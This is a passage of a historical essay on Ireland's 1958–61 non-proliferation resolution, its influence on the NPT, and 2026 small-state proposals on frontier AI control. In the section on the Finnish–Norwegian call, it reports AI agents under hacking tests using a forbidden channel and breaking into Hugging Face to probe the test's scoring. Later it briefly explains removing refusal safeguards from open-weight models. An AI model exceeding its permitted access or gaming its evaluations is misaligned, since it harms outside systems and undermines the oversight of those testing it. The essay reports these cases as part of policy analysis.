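*International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) sets out the best-known theory of how new international rules spread. The process begins with norm entrepreneurs, people who are convinced that something must change and try to persuade governments to adopt a new standard, often through an organisation such as the UN. It reaches a tipping point when roughly a third of all states have adopted the standard, including the "critical" states without which the norm could not achieve its purpose. Other states then follow, largely because they care about their reputation, and eventually governments take the norm for granted.

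Aiken fits the description of a norm entrepreneur well. He passed the tipping point in 1958, when 37 of the UN's 81 members, or 46%, voted for his paragraph, but wide acceptance of the norm did not follow. This is a rough test, because voting for a statement about a danger is not the same as accepting a rule. Still, the need to win over critical states explains the result. A ban on transfers would be useless without the United States and the Soviet Union, so the Irish spent much of their effort on American objections, even though they could have collected votes more easily elsewhere.

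Other parts of the theory fit less well. It relies heavily on persuasion, and Aiken's arguments may well have persuaded some of the smaller states. But the superpowers changed their votes when the wording suited them or, for the United States in 1961, after a new administration took office. This looks more like bargaining. The theory also predicts that early supporters of a norm will respond to pressure at home, but most of the pressure in Ireland was against Aiken.

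Writers on small and middle-sized states add that such states do best when they choose a subject where they can stand out. Hautecouverture calls disarmament Ireland's "niche", because the great powers had previously kept the subject to themselves. In a 1961 memorandum that Jonter describes, Alva Myrdal, who shaped Sweden's disarmament policy, argued that a successful proposal should benefit both superpowers, break the current deadlock and establish an agreed system of control, and that it had to do at least two of these. The Irish Resolution met only the first two of these conditions. Both superpowers could see an advantage in it, and it separated the spread of nuclear weapons from the stalled disarmament talks, but it contained no agreed system of control.

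### Doubts about the golden age

Irish diplomats and historians have often called these years a "golden age" of independent Irish diplomacy. More recent research, which Hautecouverture summarises, questions this and finds more continuity with later policy. Christophe Gillissen studied Ireland's votes and found strong support for the Western group from 1955 onwards. He describes Ireland as "a small progressive Western state" rather than a non-aligned one.

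This is a fair correction, but it makes Ireland's success easier to understand. O'Driscoll (2023) points out in *Ireland* that Aiken found his ideological friends, the United States and NATO, the hardest to convince. They could call his ideas naive but could not plausibly claim he was working for Moscow.

Historians also disagree about Aiken's motives. Hautecouverture sees the disarmament campaign as a way to raise Ireland's prestige and display its independence, much as Dillon did at the time. O'Driscoll rejects the idea that Ireland was an insincere opportunist. Aiken surely enjoyed the attention, but that does not explain why he kept going. By January 1961 his colleague MacEntee thought the publicity was wearing off, yet Aiken spent that autumn on wording changes that few people outside the delegations would have noticed.

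### What a sponsor needed

One case cannot prove that a condition was necessary. But Ireland can be compared with other possible sponsors, and with itself before 1957, and on that evidence four conditions look necessary:

- A minister who would spend years on the subject. The previous Irish government had the same advantages and made no such proposal, and Aiken's own first draft failed.
- Freedom to continue when the leading Western power objected. NATO delegations that sympathised with Aiken in 1958 would not co-sponsor his text, and Britain abstained in 1960 on wording it had helped to improve.
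- Support from the rest of the government. If Lemass had listened to the opposition in 1959, or the cabinet to MacEntee in 1961, there would have been no Irish Resolution.
- A hearing from both blocs. The Irish learned from American and British diplomats which words to change, while the Rapacki Plan shows how the West treated a proposal from the other side.

Three others look merely helpful:

- Having no weapons option. Sweden's option kept it from leading in 1958, but Japan could conceivably have built a bomb and still co-sponsored resolution 1576.
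- An anti-colonial history. It won Ireland goodwill, but Sweden got 58 votes without one.
- Co-sponsors and technical experts. Ireland had no co-sponsors in 1959 or 1961, and no disarmament section at any point in the campaign.

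## From resolution to treaty, and how much Ireland's initiative mattered

Resolution 1665 took six and a half years to become a treaty, and Ireland did little of the work. The resolution named no forum for the negotiations, but on 20 December 1961, sixteen days after adopting it, the Assembly endorsed a superpower agreement to set up the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee in Geneva. The United States and the Soviet Union co-chaired the committee, and the spread of nuclear weapons became one of its subjects. NATO and the Warsaw Pact had five seats each, though France never took its seat. The other eight went to Brazil, Burma, Ethiopia, India, Mexico, Nigeria, Sweden and the United Arab Republic.

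Aiken had turned down a place for Ireland on the committee, and he mostly stayed out of its work. According to the Wilson Center's summary, a November 1964 memorandum for the Irish cabinet left the detailed provisions to the committee and the nuclear powers because they knew about nuclear energy and had interests in it. Until 1968, Ireland held that resolution 1665 already supplied the framework.

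### The NATO fleet that held up the treaty

The Irish wording left open whether several NATO allies could run a nuclear force together, and the superpowers argued about this for most of the next five years. The United States proposed a Multilateral Force of some 25 surface ships, each with a crew from several countries, carrying 200 Polaris missiles in total. It would keep a veto over firing them. American officials saw the fleet as a way to stop proliferation, because it would give West Germany a part in NATO's nuclear defence and so less reason to build its own bomb. Soviet leaders thought it would bring German officers closer to being able to fire nuclear weapons.

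Aiken leaned towards the American view. According to the Wilson Center, he thought resolution 1665 could accommodate NATO's nuclear sharing, and he doubted the Soviet claim that a treaty would rule out the fleet. He was wrong about the fleet, the issue that delayed the treaty longest, because the final treaty did rule it out.

China exploded its first bomb on 16 October 1964. It was the fifth nuclear state and much the poorest, which partly confirmed Aiken's prediction that the bomb would reach countries with less to lose. Some Indian scientists and politicians began to argue openly that India should build its own bomb. President Johnson appointed a committee under Roswell Gilpatric, a former deputy secretary of defence, which advised him in January 1965 to give non-proliferation a much higher priority.

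The United States put a draft treaty before the Geneva committee in August 1965, and the Soviet Union sent its own to the General Assembly in September. Both followed the Irish pattern of one promise from the nuclear states and another from all other states, but they differed on the joint fleet. The American draft barred nuclear powers from putting weapons under another state's national control, or from increasing the number of states and organisations with independent power to use them. This allowed a joint fleet as long as the United States kept its veto. The Soviet draft also barred transfers to groups of states, and any share in owning, controlling or using the weapons.

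The eight committee members from outside the alliances then wrote their own text, which the Assembly adopted on 19 November 1965 as resolution 2028, by 93 votes to none with five abstentions. Its principles were that the treaty should have no loopholes, which suited the Soviet Union, and that it should strike an acceptable balance of obligations between nuclear and non-nuclear states and be a step towards disarmament. The demand for balance went well beyond the Irish bargain, since resolution 1665 had asked the nuclear states only to refrain from passing on what they had.

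From then on the Assembly treated resolution 2028 as its instructions to the negotiators. The UN General Assembly's *Resolutions Adopted on the Reports of the First Committee* (1966) includes three texts on non-proliferation from that November. Two reaffirm resolution 2028, and none mentions resolution 1665 by number. In one, the Assembly acknowledged that governments had not yet agreed on a treaty. In another, it called for a conference of non-nuclear states, to be held by July 1968, to discuss how they could best protect themselves. The conference met only after the treaty had opened for signature, too late to influence its terms.

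By 1966 the fleet was in trouble for other reasons. France opposed it, Britain was lukewarm, and Johnson had stopped pressing the allies on it in December 1964. In autumn 1966 American and Soviet negotiators agreed to prohibit transfers "to any recipient whatsoever". An alliance fleet would be a recipient, so the United States was giving it up. In exchange, the Soviet Union accepted a text that did not mention American warheads on allied territory. American officials told their allies that stationing was not a transfer, since the United States kept control of the warheads unless it decided to go to war, at which point the treaty would no longer apply. They told Moscow about this interpretation, and Moscow did not challenge it publicly.

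The two governments submitted separate but identical drafts on 24 August 1967. The United Nations' *Disarmament and Related Matters* records that everyone on the committee welcomed this, but only Canada, Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia and Poland supported the text without reservations.

### What the non-nuclear states added

The superpowers left Article III, on inspection, blank in their identical drafts because they could not agree on it. The difficulty was Euratom, the nuclear energy community of six Western European states, which had its own inspectors. Its members did not want the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to replace them, and the Soviet Union did not want West Germany's partners to do the inspecting. Sweden proposed that the IAEA inspect the non-nuclear states and, gradually, the civilian nuclear work of the nuclear powers.

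The final article allowed states to make agreements with the IAEA singly or as a group, which solved the Euratom problem, but it dropped Sweden's other idea, so only non-nuclear states have to accept inspection. The Irish had tried the same unequal arrangement in November 1961, before moving inspection to the preamble. Aiken had also proposed in his first speech, in September 1958, that states renouncing the bomb should accept UN supervision of their peaceful nuclear work. The safeguards article therefore has an Irish precedent, though not in the Irish Resolution itself.

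Several developing countries cared more about peaceful nuclear energy than about the weapons. India's delegate in Geneva, V. C. Trivedi, said in 1967 that his government could "tolerate a nuclear weapons apartheid" but not an atomic apartheid in economic development. The superpowers' draft already had an article on peaceful use, but Mexico wanted to move their promise to share the benefits from the preamble to the binding part of the treaty. Jonathan Hunt's *The Nuclear Club* describes the Mexican diplomat Alfonso García Robles still pressing for revisions on 16 May 1968. García Robles told the First Committee that the new treaty banning nuclear weapons in Latin America was far better than the draft because it did not discriminate. The final Article IV recognises a right to peaceful nuclear energy and commits states to help others with it if they can.

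Brazil and India also wanted non-nuclear states to be free to develop nuclear explosives for peaceful purposes such as digging canals. They lost the argument because nobody could tell such a device from a bomb.

The disarmament pledge had a similar history. In the August 1967 drafts, the nuclear powers declared their intention to end the arms race only in the preamble. Mexico proposed moving this into the body of the treaty, too. Romania wanted a separate article committing the nuclear powers to stop making the weapons, reduce their stocks and finally destroy them. Brazil wanted a firm undertaking to halt the arms race, and India insisted that the treaty must stop the nuclear powers' own production. The result was Article VI, in which all parties undertake to negotiate in good faith on ending the nuclear arms race and on disarmament. It is closest to Mexico's proposal, the mildest of the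 four. It sets no deadline and does not require the negotiations to produce a result.

A British proposal proved nearly as important. The superpowers had provided for a conference after five years to review how the treaty was working, and Britain suggested that it also check whether states were fulfilling the purposes in the preamble. Disarmament was one of those purposes, so the non-nuclear states gained a regular occasion to ask what the nuclear powers had done to disarm.

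They did much less well on security guarantees. In 1966 the Assembly had asked the Geneva committee to consider a promise by the nuclear powers never to use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear states that had none on their territory. This would have protected Soviet allies without Soviet warheads, but not West Germany and other NATO allies with American ones. Romania, Nigeria, India and the United Arab Republic made proposals on guarantees the following year, but the treaty contains no guarantees. Instead, on 19 June 1968 the Security Council passed a resolution promising action if anyone attacked or threatened a non-nuclear state with nuclear weapons, although the permanent members could veto any such action.

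The First Committee held 27 meetings on the treaty between April and June 1968, by Hunt's count. Ireland did not support holding it up. Aiken thought that once the superpowers agreed, other states should sign out of enlightened self-interest and not delay over finer points. The Assembly commended the treaty on 12 June by 95 votes to four, with India, Brazil and France among the 21 states that abstained. Fifty-five states signed on 1 July. According to *Disarmament and Non-Proliferation*, from Ireland's Department of Foreign Affairs, Aiken was invited to sign first in honour of Ireland's pioneering role.

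### The two texts side by side

| | Resolution 1665 (1961) | NPT (1968) | Who pressed for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear states | Not to relinquish control of the weapons to states without them, or pass on manufacturing information | Not to transfer weapons or control of them to anybody, or help non-nuclear states get them (Article I) | The Soviet Union, against the NATO fleet |
| Other states | Not to make the weapons or acquire control of them | The same, and not to seek or accept help in making them (Article II) | The United States and the Soviet Union |
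| Inspection | In the preamble | Required of non-nuclear states (Article III) | The United States and, in a broader form, Sweden |
| Peaceful nuclear energy | Not mentioned | A right to it, and cooperation (Article IV) | Mexico and other non-nuclear states |
| Disarmament | No promise | Negotiations in good faith (Article VI) | Mexico, Romania, Brazil and India |
| Which states count as nuclear | Not defined | Those that had exploded a device before 1967 (Article IX) | The United States and the Soviet Union |

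Articles I and II recognisably contain the Irish bargain. In the resolution, non-nuclear states promise not to "manufacture or otherwise acquire control" of nuclear weapons, and Article II repeats the words "manufacture or otherwise acquire". The treaty's preamble refers to General Assembly resolutions on preventing the "wider dissemination" of nuclear weapons, which was the title Ireland gave its agenda item in 1959. Negotiators had stopped using that term by 1968, so the preamble is clearly referring to the Irish campaign.

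The changes to those two articles mostly closed gaps. Resolution 1665 forbade giving up control to "States", and American officials had argued that a joint fleet was not a state. The treaty ended that argument by forbidding transfer to "any recipient whatsoever". The resolution also let non-nuclear states seek help in building a bomb as long as no nuclear state gave it, whereas Article II forbids them from seeking any help. The treaty also refers to transferring control rather than relinquishing it, a change India had requested without success in 1961.

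The additions changed the treaty's purpose. Nuclear Policy 101 (2021), a set of teaching materials, associates the Irish Resolution with a "first" NPT bargain and distinguishes two fears behind the treaty. One was that the spread of nuclear weapons would set off a wider war, as Aiken had warned in 1958. The other was the superpowers' own arms race. Anyone interpreting the treaty has to decide which fear comes first. Two of its sponsors disagreed when the First Committee took up the text on 26 April 1968. Arthur Goldberg, for the United States, said the treaty had three major purposes: stopping the spread of nuclear weapons, promoting the peaceful use of nuclear energy and encouraging disarmament. Vasily Kuznetsov, for the Soviet Union, said its predominant purpose was to close every channel to the weapons. Kuznetsov's description is much closer to resolution 1665 than Goldberg's is.

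### Why the superpowers accepted it

O'Driscoll argues from Irish and other archives that Aiken was the "central architect" of the first multilateral initiative against proliferation, and that resolution 1665 was the direct antecedent of the NPT. The evidence for both claims is good. Aiken had the idea, spent four autumns on it and overcame opposition in New York, Dublin and NATO. But papers about his campaign cannot show why Moscow and Washington reached agreement in 1966, so they don't establish how much the initiative did to bring about the treaty. *How Ireland helped avoid nuclear war*, a news report on declassified American papers, says the Irish proposal became the basis of a treaty that helped prevent the Cold War from turning hot. The papers support the claim that the proposal became the basis of the treaty, but a few telegrams can hardly show that the treaty had this effect on the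 Cold War as a whole.

Most rival explanations start from what the superpowers wanted. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman (2015), in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, combine two older theories. In the "grand bargain" theory, most states give up the bomb willingly because they prefer a world where few have it. In the "cartel" theory, the superpowers force the rest to go without. Coe and Vaynman think neither consent nor coercion would work alone. Some states will want the bomb whatever others do, so they have to be coerced, but this is practical only if there are few of them. The superpowers also have to act together, because otherwise each would fear that the other would take advantage if it restrained its own allies. On their account, the two governments became willing to do this after seeing how troublesome France and China became with weapons of their own.

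In *Article Review Forum 68* (Maddux and Macdonald, 2017), Julia Macdonald found the article's argument convincing, but the historian Leopoldo Nuti did not accept its account of why the superpowers changed their minds. He thinks the Soviet Union was always more worried about Germany than about China. To explain the American change, he points to the growth of Soviet missile forces. While American cities were fairly safe, Washington could share nuclear weapons with allies to keep them loyal, with little risk to itself. Once the Soviet Union could strike back, a war that an ally started might destroy the United States, so central control became more important.

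Nuti seems right about Moscow. From 1962 to 1966, Soviet diplomats were trying to stop a proposed NATO nuclear fleet with Germans among its crews, rather than to constrain China, which was never likely to sign a treaty anyway. He may be too quick to dismiss the Chinese test's influence on Washington, where President Johnson set up the Gilpatric committee within weeks of it. Whichever mattered more, Ireland had no influence over the fleet plan or the Chinese test.

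The Vietnam War may also have mattered. *Into the bargain*, Hunt's doctoral dissertation, argues that Johnson gave up the Multilateral Force for a treaty partly to quiet antiwar dissent at home. The dissertation calls Soviet-American cooperation "necessary but not sufficient". The treaty also needed broad consent to be legitimate, and non-nuclear states used that need to write some of their preferences into it. Hunt is sometimes cited for the view that the superpowers simply imposed the NPT, which goes further than the dissertation does, although his later book quotes Walt Rostow, Johnson's national security adviser, on their compelling common interest in stopping "the potential diffusion of power".

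The timing also suggests that the resolution did not cause the superpowers to accept a treaty. Both endorsed it in December 1961, but for the next three years the United States kept promoting a fleet that the Soviet Union thought would violate it. The breakthrough came after China's nuclear test and after the fleet had lost support. If the resolution had put much pressure on either government, one of them would probably have changed its position sooner.

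Aiken's initiative could still have mattered under Coe and Vaynman's theory, because the theory requires most states to comply willingly. He had designed his two promises to make willing compliance safe. Hal Brands, another reviewer in the forum, likewise writes that states show restraint partly because they expect the great powers to stop their competitors. Hunt's book lists many such states. India's smaller neighbours, for example, had no prospect of building a bomb and good reason to want India not to have one. Some governments needed more persuasion, and the superpowers used threats and favours to get certain clients to sign.

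### What would have happened without Ireland

Without Aiken's September 1958 speech, the first vote on a separate nonproliferation resolution would probably have come two or three years later than it did. Sweden, Canada and India, the most likely alternative sponsors, each had reasons not to raise the subject on its own in the Assembly in 1958. American forecasters would still have worried about new nuclear states, and the Western disarmament package of 1957 already contained a pledge not to transfer nuclear weapons or accept them.

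Without Ireland's resolution, Sweden's plan of 1961 might well have served as the Assembly's main statement on nuclear spread. But ten NATO members voted against that plan in committee, and its opponents included the United States, Britain and France. It is also doubtful that Sweden would have acted without three years of debate on Ireland's proposals to build on.

The treaty itself would probably have come in 1968 or soon afterwards even without Ireland. Its main obstacle until late 1966 was the Multilateral Force, which resolution 1665 did nothing to remove. The Chinese test in October 1964 would have put proliferation on every government's agenda anyway. That left two years for drafting before the superpowers settled their dispute, and they could have started from the pledge of 1957. Without Ireland, the treaty might have taken a year or two longer, because the negotiators would have had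 to argue about "give", "supply" and "control" for the first time while also arguing about the force.

Ireland may have made more difference to the wording. The Soviet Union had long wanted a ban on stationing nuclear weapons abroad, but it accepted the Irish phrase about control in 1960 and 1961. Its 1965 draft treaty was aimed at the sharing of control and did not ban stationing. If the Soviet Union had never accepted the Irish phrase, it might have held out for such a ban, which NATO would have refused. But by the mid-1960s the Soviet Union also had less reason to want stationing banned, because it was preparing to store nuclear warheads on its own allies' territory, and this may also explain the change.

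The timing of the first debate may also have helped. The Assembly agreed on the principle without objection in 1961, when China had no bomb and Beijing's absence from the UN seemed a more distant problem. Had the first debate come in 1965, India would already have faced a nuclear-armed neighbour. Still, India did not join the treaty, despite its assent in 1961. It abstained in the 1968 vote and tested a nuclear device in 1974.

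So Ireland had the most influence on the agenda. Nobody else had made the spread of nuclear weapons a separate subject for the Assembly, and Ireland did so about six years before the Chinese test would have forced everyone to address it. Its contribution to the text was shared, since the idea of a promise from each side already existed in 1957. Ireland took that idea out of a stalled package and found words that both superpowers could vote for. There is little evidence that Ireland caused either superpower to accept a treaty. Mexico contributed more than Ireland to the disarmament pledge, and the two countries played almost no part in ending the Multilateral Force.

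### How the bargain has held

Nine states have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than most people expected. President Kennedy warned in March 1963 that 15 to 25 states might have them by the 1970s, as Carl Robichaud recalls in the magazine Asterisk. A secret study for Kennedy had named eight states that might build them within ten years: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. Only China and Israel had the bomb by 1973. India and South Africa followed, and South Africa later dismantled its weapons. The other four never built any. Pakistan and North Korea, which did, were not on the list.

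It is hard to say how much of this the treaty achieved. States that never wanted a bomb had the least to lose by signing, so a low rate of proliferation among members could simply reflect who joined. Some earlier studies found that the treaty had little effect, but Coe and Vaynman infer that the regime has substantially reduced proliferation. They compiled data on how the superpowers reacted when states refused to join or broke the rules, and found the pattern their theory predicts. Their inference depends on the theory being right about what those states would have done without pressure.

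Robichaud gives the early treaty little credit, comparing it to a white picket fence. France and China did not join, nor did several states with active weapons programmes, and inspectors could visit only what governments declared. In his account, the treaty became a barrier after India's nuclear test in 1974. Exporting countries agreed on a list of nuclear goods that required safeguards, and then on wider controls. The United States renewed its guarantees to allies that went without the bomb, while the Soviet Union suppressed nuclear ambitions among its own allies. Robichaud thinks a fourth influence, the norm against acquiring the weapons, may have mattered more than any of these. If so, Ireland's early work looks more important than the weak treaty of 1968 would suggest, although the norm's influence is the hardest of the four to measure.

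*A subtle call to greatness* (Craig, Ruzicka and Egeland, 2024) finds that the end of the Cold War strengthened American efforts against proliferation, because states outside the treaty could no longer escape pressure by exploiting the superpower rivalry. If the regime had depended on two superpowers acting together, as the collusion theory holds, it should have weakened when one of them collapsed. Cooperation between the two may have been needed to write the rules, but a single dominant power was better placed to enforce them.

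The treaty's parties extended it indefinitely in 1995 and now number 191. They have kept the promise not to spread nuclear weapons better than the promise to negotiate disarmament. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, expired in February 2026 with no successor. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) reports that China's nuclear build-up is accelerating and that France has announced an expansion.

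The parties met that spring to review the treaty and, for the third conference in a row, failed to agree on a final document. The immediate cause was a dispute over a sentence saying that Iran could never acquire nuclear weapons. But the disarmament section had already lost most of its content. According to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), successive drafts removed or weakened passages on the urgency of disarmament, the expansion of arsenals, a replacement for New START and a halt to producing fissile material. They also dropped the principle that extending the treaty indefinitely did not entitle anyone to keep nuclear weapons indefinitely.

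*2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that the five recognised nuclear states worked together on these cuts even while accusing one another of secret tests and arms build-ups. The final draft called only for "constructive dialogue" that might help future talks. The United States had wanted to remove the language supporting a test ban, but other governments kept it in. Several European delegations still defended NATO's nuclear sharing as compatible with the treaty, and the final draft left out a passage expressing concern about new nuclear-sharing arrangements.

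After the conference closed, Ireland issued a statement on behalf of Brazil, Egypt, Mexico, New Zealand, South Africa and itself. The six governments said they would have expected more flexibility from the nuclear-weapon states, given the flexibility many other states had shown.

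## What small and middle-sized states have proposed on AI

In September 2026 Ireland's prime minister, Micheál Martin, signed an appeal by Finland and Norway for tighter control of frontier AI. The appeal is the closest effort so far to Aiken's initiative, because two small countries without a leading AI company took a new danger to the UN and asked other governments to back them. Small and middle-sized states have also worked on a scientific panel, on military AI and, for much longer, on a treaty about autonomous weapons. But none of these efforts includes the two promises of the Irish bargain, not to pass on the most dangerous capabilities and not to acquire them.

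### The Finnish–Norwegian call

Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched their appeal in New York on 21 September, during the General Assembly's annual leaders' meeting. An incident in July had made the subject urgent. Perspektif's *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı* (2026) describes how AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability went beyond their limits and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. Researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, found that about 1,200 agents had joined a message channel they were not allowed to use, and that about 700 took part in the attack. The agents were mainly trying to find out how the test's automatic scoring worked.

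*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) cites AI systems that have bypassed testing safeguards and gained access to real-world systems. Its signatories insist that AI must stay under human direction. They ask companies to develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before release and evaluation by independent experts with enough access to judge the risks. They ask governments and regional organisations to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that countries in every region have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation. They ask UN members to build on existing international bodies and to "explore creating" an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

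A capability threshold is a level of ability that governments or companies treat as a warning sign, such as being able to guide a novice through making a biological weapon. The signatories do not name any thresholds or say who should choose them.

The institution is the most ambitious part of the call. Aiken never found an answer to the objection that nobody could check whether the nuclear powers were keeping their promises, and a body able to verify what AI companies were doing would help with the same problem. But the signatories only ask governments to explore the idea, with no deadline. Even resolution 1380, the weakest of the Irish Resolutions, described an agreement and referred it to a particular committee. The timing in the Finnish–Norwegian plan is also awkward, because states would meet after a model had crossed a threshold. The nuclear equivalent would be calling a conference after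 each country's first test. A meeting at that point could still decide who else should get the capability, but the call doesn't suggest using it for that.

The word "mandatory" is also weaker than it looks, because the signatories address that request to companies, which can change testing rules they write for themselves. Only governments can make testing compulsory, and the request to governments mentions standards and transparency, not legislation. In *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), a press release from the President of the Republic of Finland issued the same day, Støre stressed that the most advanced models must develop at a speed that lets people keep control of them, but the call itself contains no limit on speed.

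### Who signed

Reports of how many countries signed the call range from 20 to 26, partly because more countries joined and partly because people counted differently. The call launched with 22 names representing 20 countries, because Finland's president and prime minister both signed and Ursula von der Leyen signed for the European Commission. *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026) gives a figure of 22 countries, which looks like a count of the names. The Dutch government published the call the day after the launch, and *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives 21 countries plus the Commission. Either another country had joined overnight or this count included Finland twice. France joined on 23 September, and by 25 September the Norwegian government's list had reached 26 countries plus the Commission, according to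 Perspektif.

Ireland, Canada and Singapore signed at the launch. Switzerland and Israel did not, and Perspektif names only France among the countries that joined in the following days. The original twenty included larger states such as Germany, Spain, Türkiye and Australia, and non-Western states such as Kenya, South Africa, Kazakhstan, Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates. Neither the United States nor China signed, and on 22 September President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI.

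Twenty-six countries are about 13% of the UN's 193 members. Finnemore and Sikkink's tipping point of roughly a third would now be about 64 countries. Aiken's paragraph got votes from 46% of the members in 1958, but the comparison is a little unfair, because a delegate who is already present can vote for a paragraph more easily than a head of government can decide to sign a declaration.

Finland and Norway issued a joint statement that other leaders can endorse, instead of putting a draft resolution before the UN General Assembly. The weakness of this method is that a government that dislikes the statement can decline to sign it without recording an abstention or giving its reasons in a debate. Finland and Norway therefore have a list of supporters but, unlike the Irish, no record of objections to help them revise their text.

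### What has followed

The first complaint came from people who wanted much more. Anthony Aguirre heads the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI. He welcomed the leaders' statements that week but said the situation required practical solutions. He wanted every country to license AI companies, make them liable for serious harm, and bar them from its market if they could not meet basic safety requirements. He also called for a halt to developing the most dangerous capabilities, above all recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.

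That halt is a promise not to acquire something, so in that respect it is closer to the Irish bargain than anything in the call. But it would restrict the leading companies and countries most, whereas Aiken did not ask the nuclear states to give up anything they already had.

Governments and companies have mostly followed up on the call's milder requests. On 23 September the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face briefed the Security Council and asked for common testing standards and better disclosure of incidents. Norway's government has made frontier AI safety its main priority for 2027, when it chairs digital cooperation among the Nordic and Baltic countries, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (2026).

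Britain did not sign the call but has moved closer to its sponsors. In the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 12 November, the two governments agreed to cooperate more closely on AI security, international governance, computing power and defence. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, has said that he wants to broker a global AI agreement while Britain presides over the G20 group of large economies. Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026) reports that Britain intends to bring international AI standards to the G20 in 2027. This would give the subject a forum, which the Irish Resolution lacked, but would move it from the General Assembly, where every state has a vote, to a group that most small states do not belong to.

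### The Paris Call

On 9 November President Emmanuel Macron hosted about 50 leaders, executives and researchers, most of them by video, to agree on a second declaration. France is not a small state, but the other governments that signed that day were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway. All six had already endorsed the September call, which the new declaration cites.

The lists of signatories differ again. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists the six governments, ten companies and four research or civil-society groups, and describes the declaration as open to new endorsements. A day later, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine governments, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and Britain, and nine companies, omitting the Japanese firm Sakana AI. Ireland, Singapore, Switzerland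 and Israel are on neither list. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the meeting, but the United States did not sign, and neither did China, Google or Meta.

The signatories promise to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and to publish the non-sensitive results. Developers promise to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, to support independent evaluation where appropriate, and to be able to shut down models under their control, even during training. Governments promise confidential channels for whistleblowers. All signatories are to share information about serious incidents. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that the declaration sets no shared limits on risk, and reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, considers it too weak.

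The Paris Call is an important improvement on the September text because AI companies signed it, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. In 1961 governments held the capability that Ireland wanted to contain, so a promise by governments was enough. Companies now build the frontier AI models and decide whether to release them. A rule that bound only states would not cover the companies that make those decisions.

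In other ways the signatories retreated. They dropped the capability thresholds and replaced the international institution with a recognition of the value of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and the Dutch version both list "verification" among the matters on which signatories want immediate results, but the Canadian version leaves it out. This is one word in a long declaration, and the difference may only reflect a late draft, but the Americans and the Irish argued about verification for three years.

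One passage in the Paris Call comes close to addressing whether capabilities should be passed on to others. It concerns open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and which a company cannot take back once it has published the weights. People can also remove the safeguards, for example by "abliteration", which means altering the weights so that the model stops refusing harmful requests. The developers acknowledge this risk and say it is important to address it "while preserving the benefits of open-weight development". So they treat the removal of safeguards as the problem and the wide distribution of the model as worth protecting.

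That position is defensible for most models, because open weights help researchers, including safety researchers, and most models cannot do catastrophic harm. But it is nearly the opposite of a promise not to transfer, and it makes no exception for a model so capable that its developer should not publish it.

### The scientific panel and military AI

Within the UN, small and middle-sized states have guided several decisions on AI, but usually as chairs or drafters rather than as advocates of their own plans. In August 2025 the General Assembly set up the 40-member Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and an annual meeting of governments called the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Costa Rica and Spain led the negotiations as co-facilitators. A co-facilitator looks for wording that the whole membership can accept, whereas Aiken promoted his own proposal. Governments had already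 agreed on the idea of both the panel and the dialogue in the 2024 Global Digital Compact, which Sweden and Zambia facilitated.

The panel assesses evidence but does not prescribe policy, and it cannot ask a government to refrain from anything. Neither the panel nor the Dialogue covers military uses. The panel's nearest Irish equivalent is the study commission that Aiken asked for in 1958. It can already attract attention, and it warned that existing safeguards were "unravelling" on the day Finland and Norway launched their call.

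The Netherlands and South Korea were more active on military AI. After hosting the first two international summits on its responsible use, they sponsored a resolution that the Assembly adopted in December 2024, with Russia and North Korea voting against. The Assembly affirmed that international law applies to AI in the military domain and asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views. The resolution resembles the Swedish inquiry of 1961 more than the Irish Resolution, but it does not raise the possibility of renouncing a military use of AI or keeping it from others.

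### Twelve years of talks on autonomous weapons

Among AI issues, governments have argued longest about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human operator. Since 2014 they have mostly done so under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular arms. In 2018 Austria, Brazil and Chile proposed that the treaty's members negotiate a legally binding agreement on human control over such weapons, but the members did not agree to start negotiations. In 2023 Austria took the subject to the UN General Assembly, which voted 152 to 4, with 11 abstentions, for a resolution that only requested governments' views.

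The convention's members met in Geneva from 16 November 2026 for a review conference, held about every five years. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), drawing on the Guardian's reporting, names Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama as leaders of the push for a treaty within one year. They had wide support by the middle of the week. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counts 98 states in favour of a binding instrument in its *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

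That would probably have been enough if the conference had voted, but the convention works by consensus, so any of its 128 parties can block a decision. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that Russia held up the agenda on the first day and at the end refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report. The conference ended with an agreement to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". According to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026), a group of experts will continue drafting until 2028 and will recommend whether to make the instrument legally binding.

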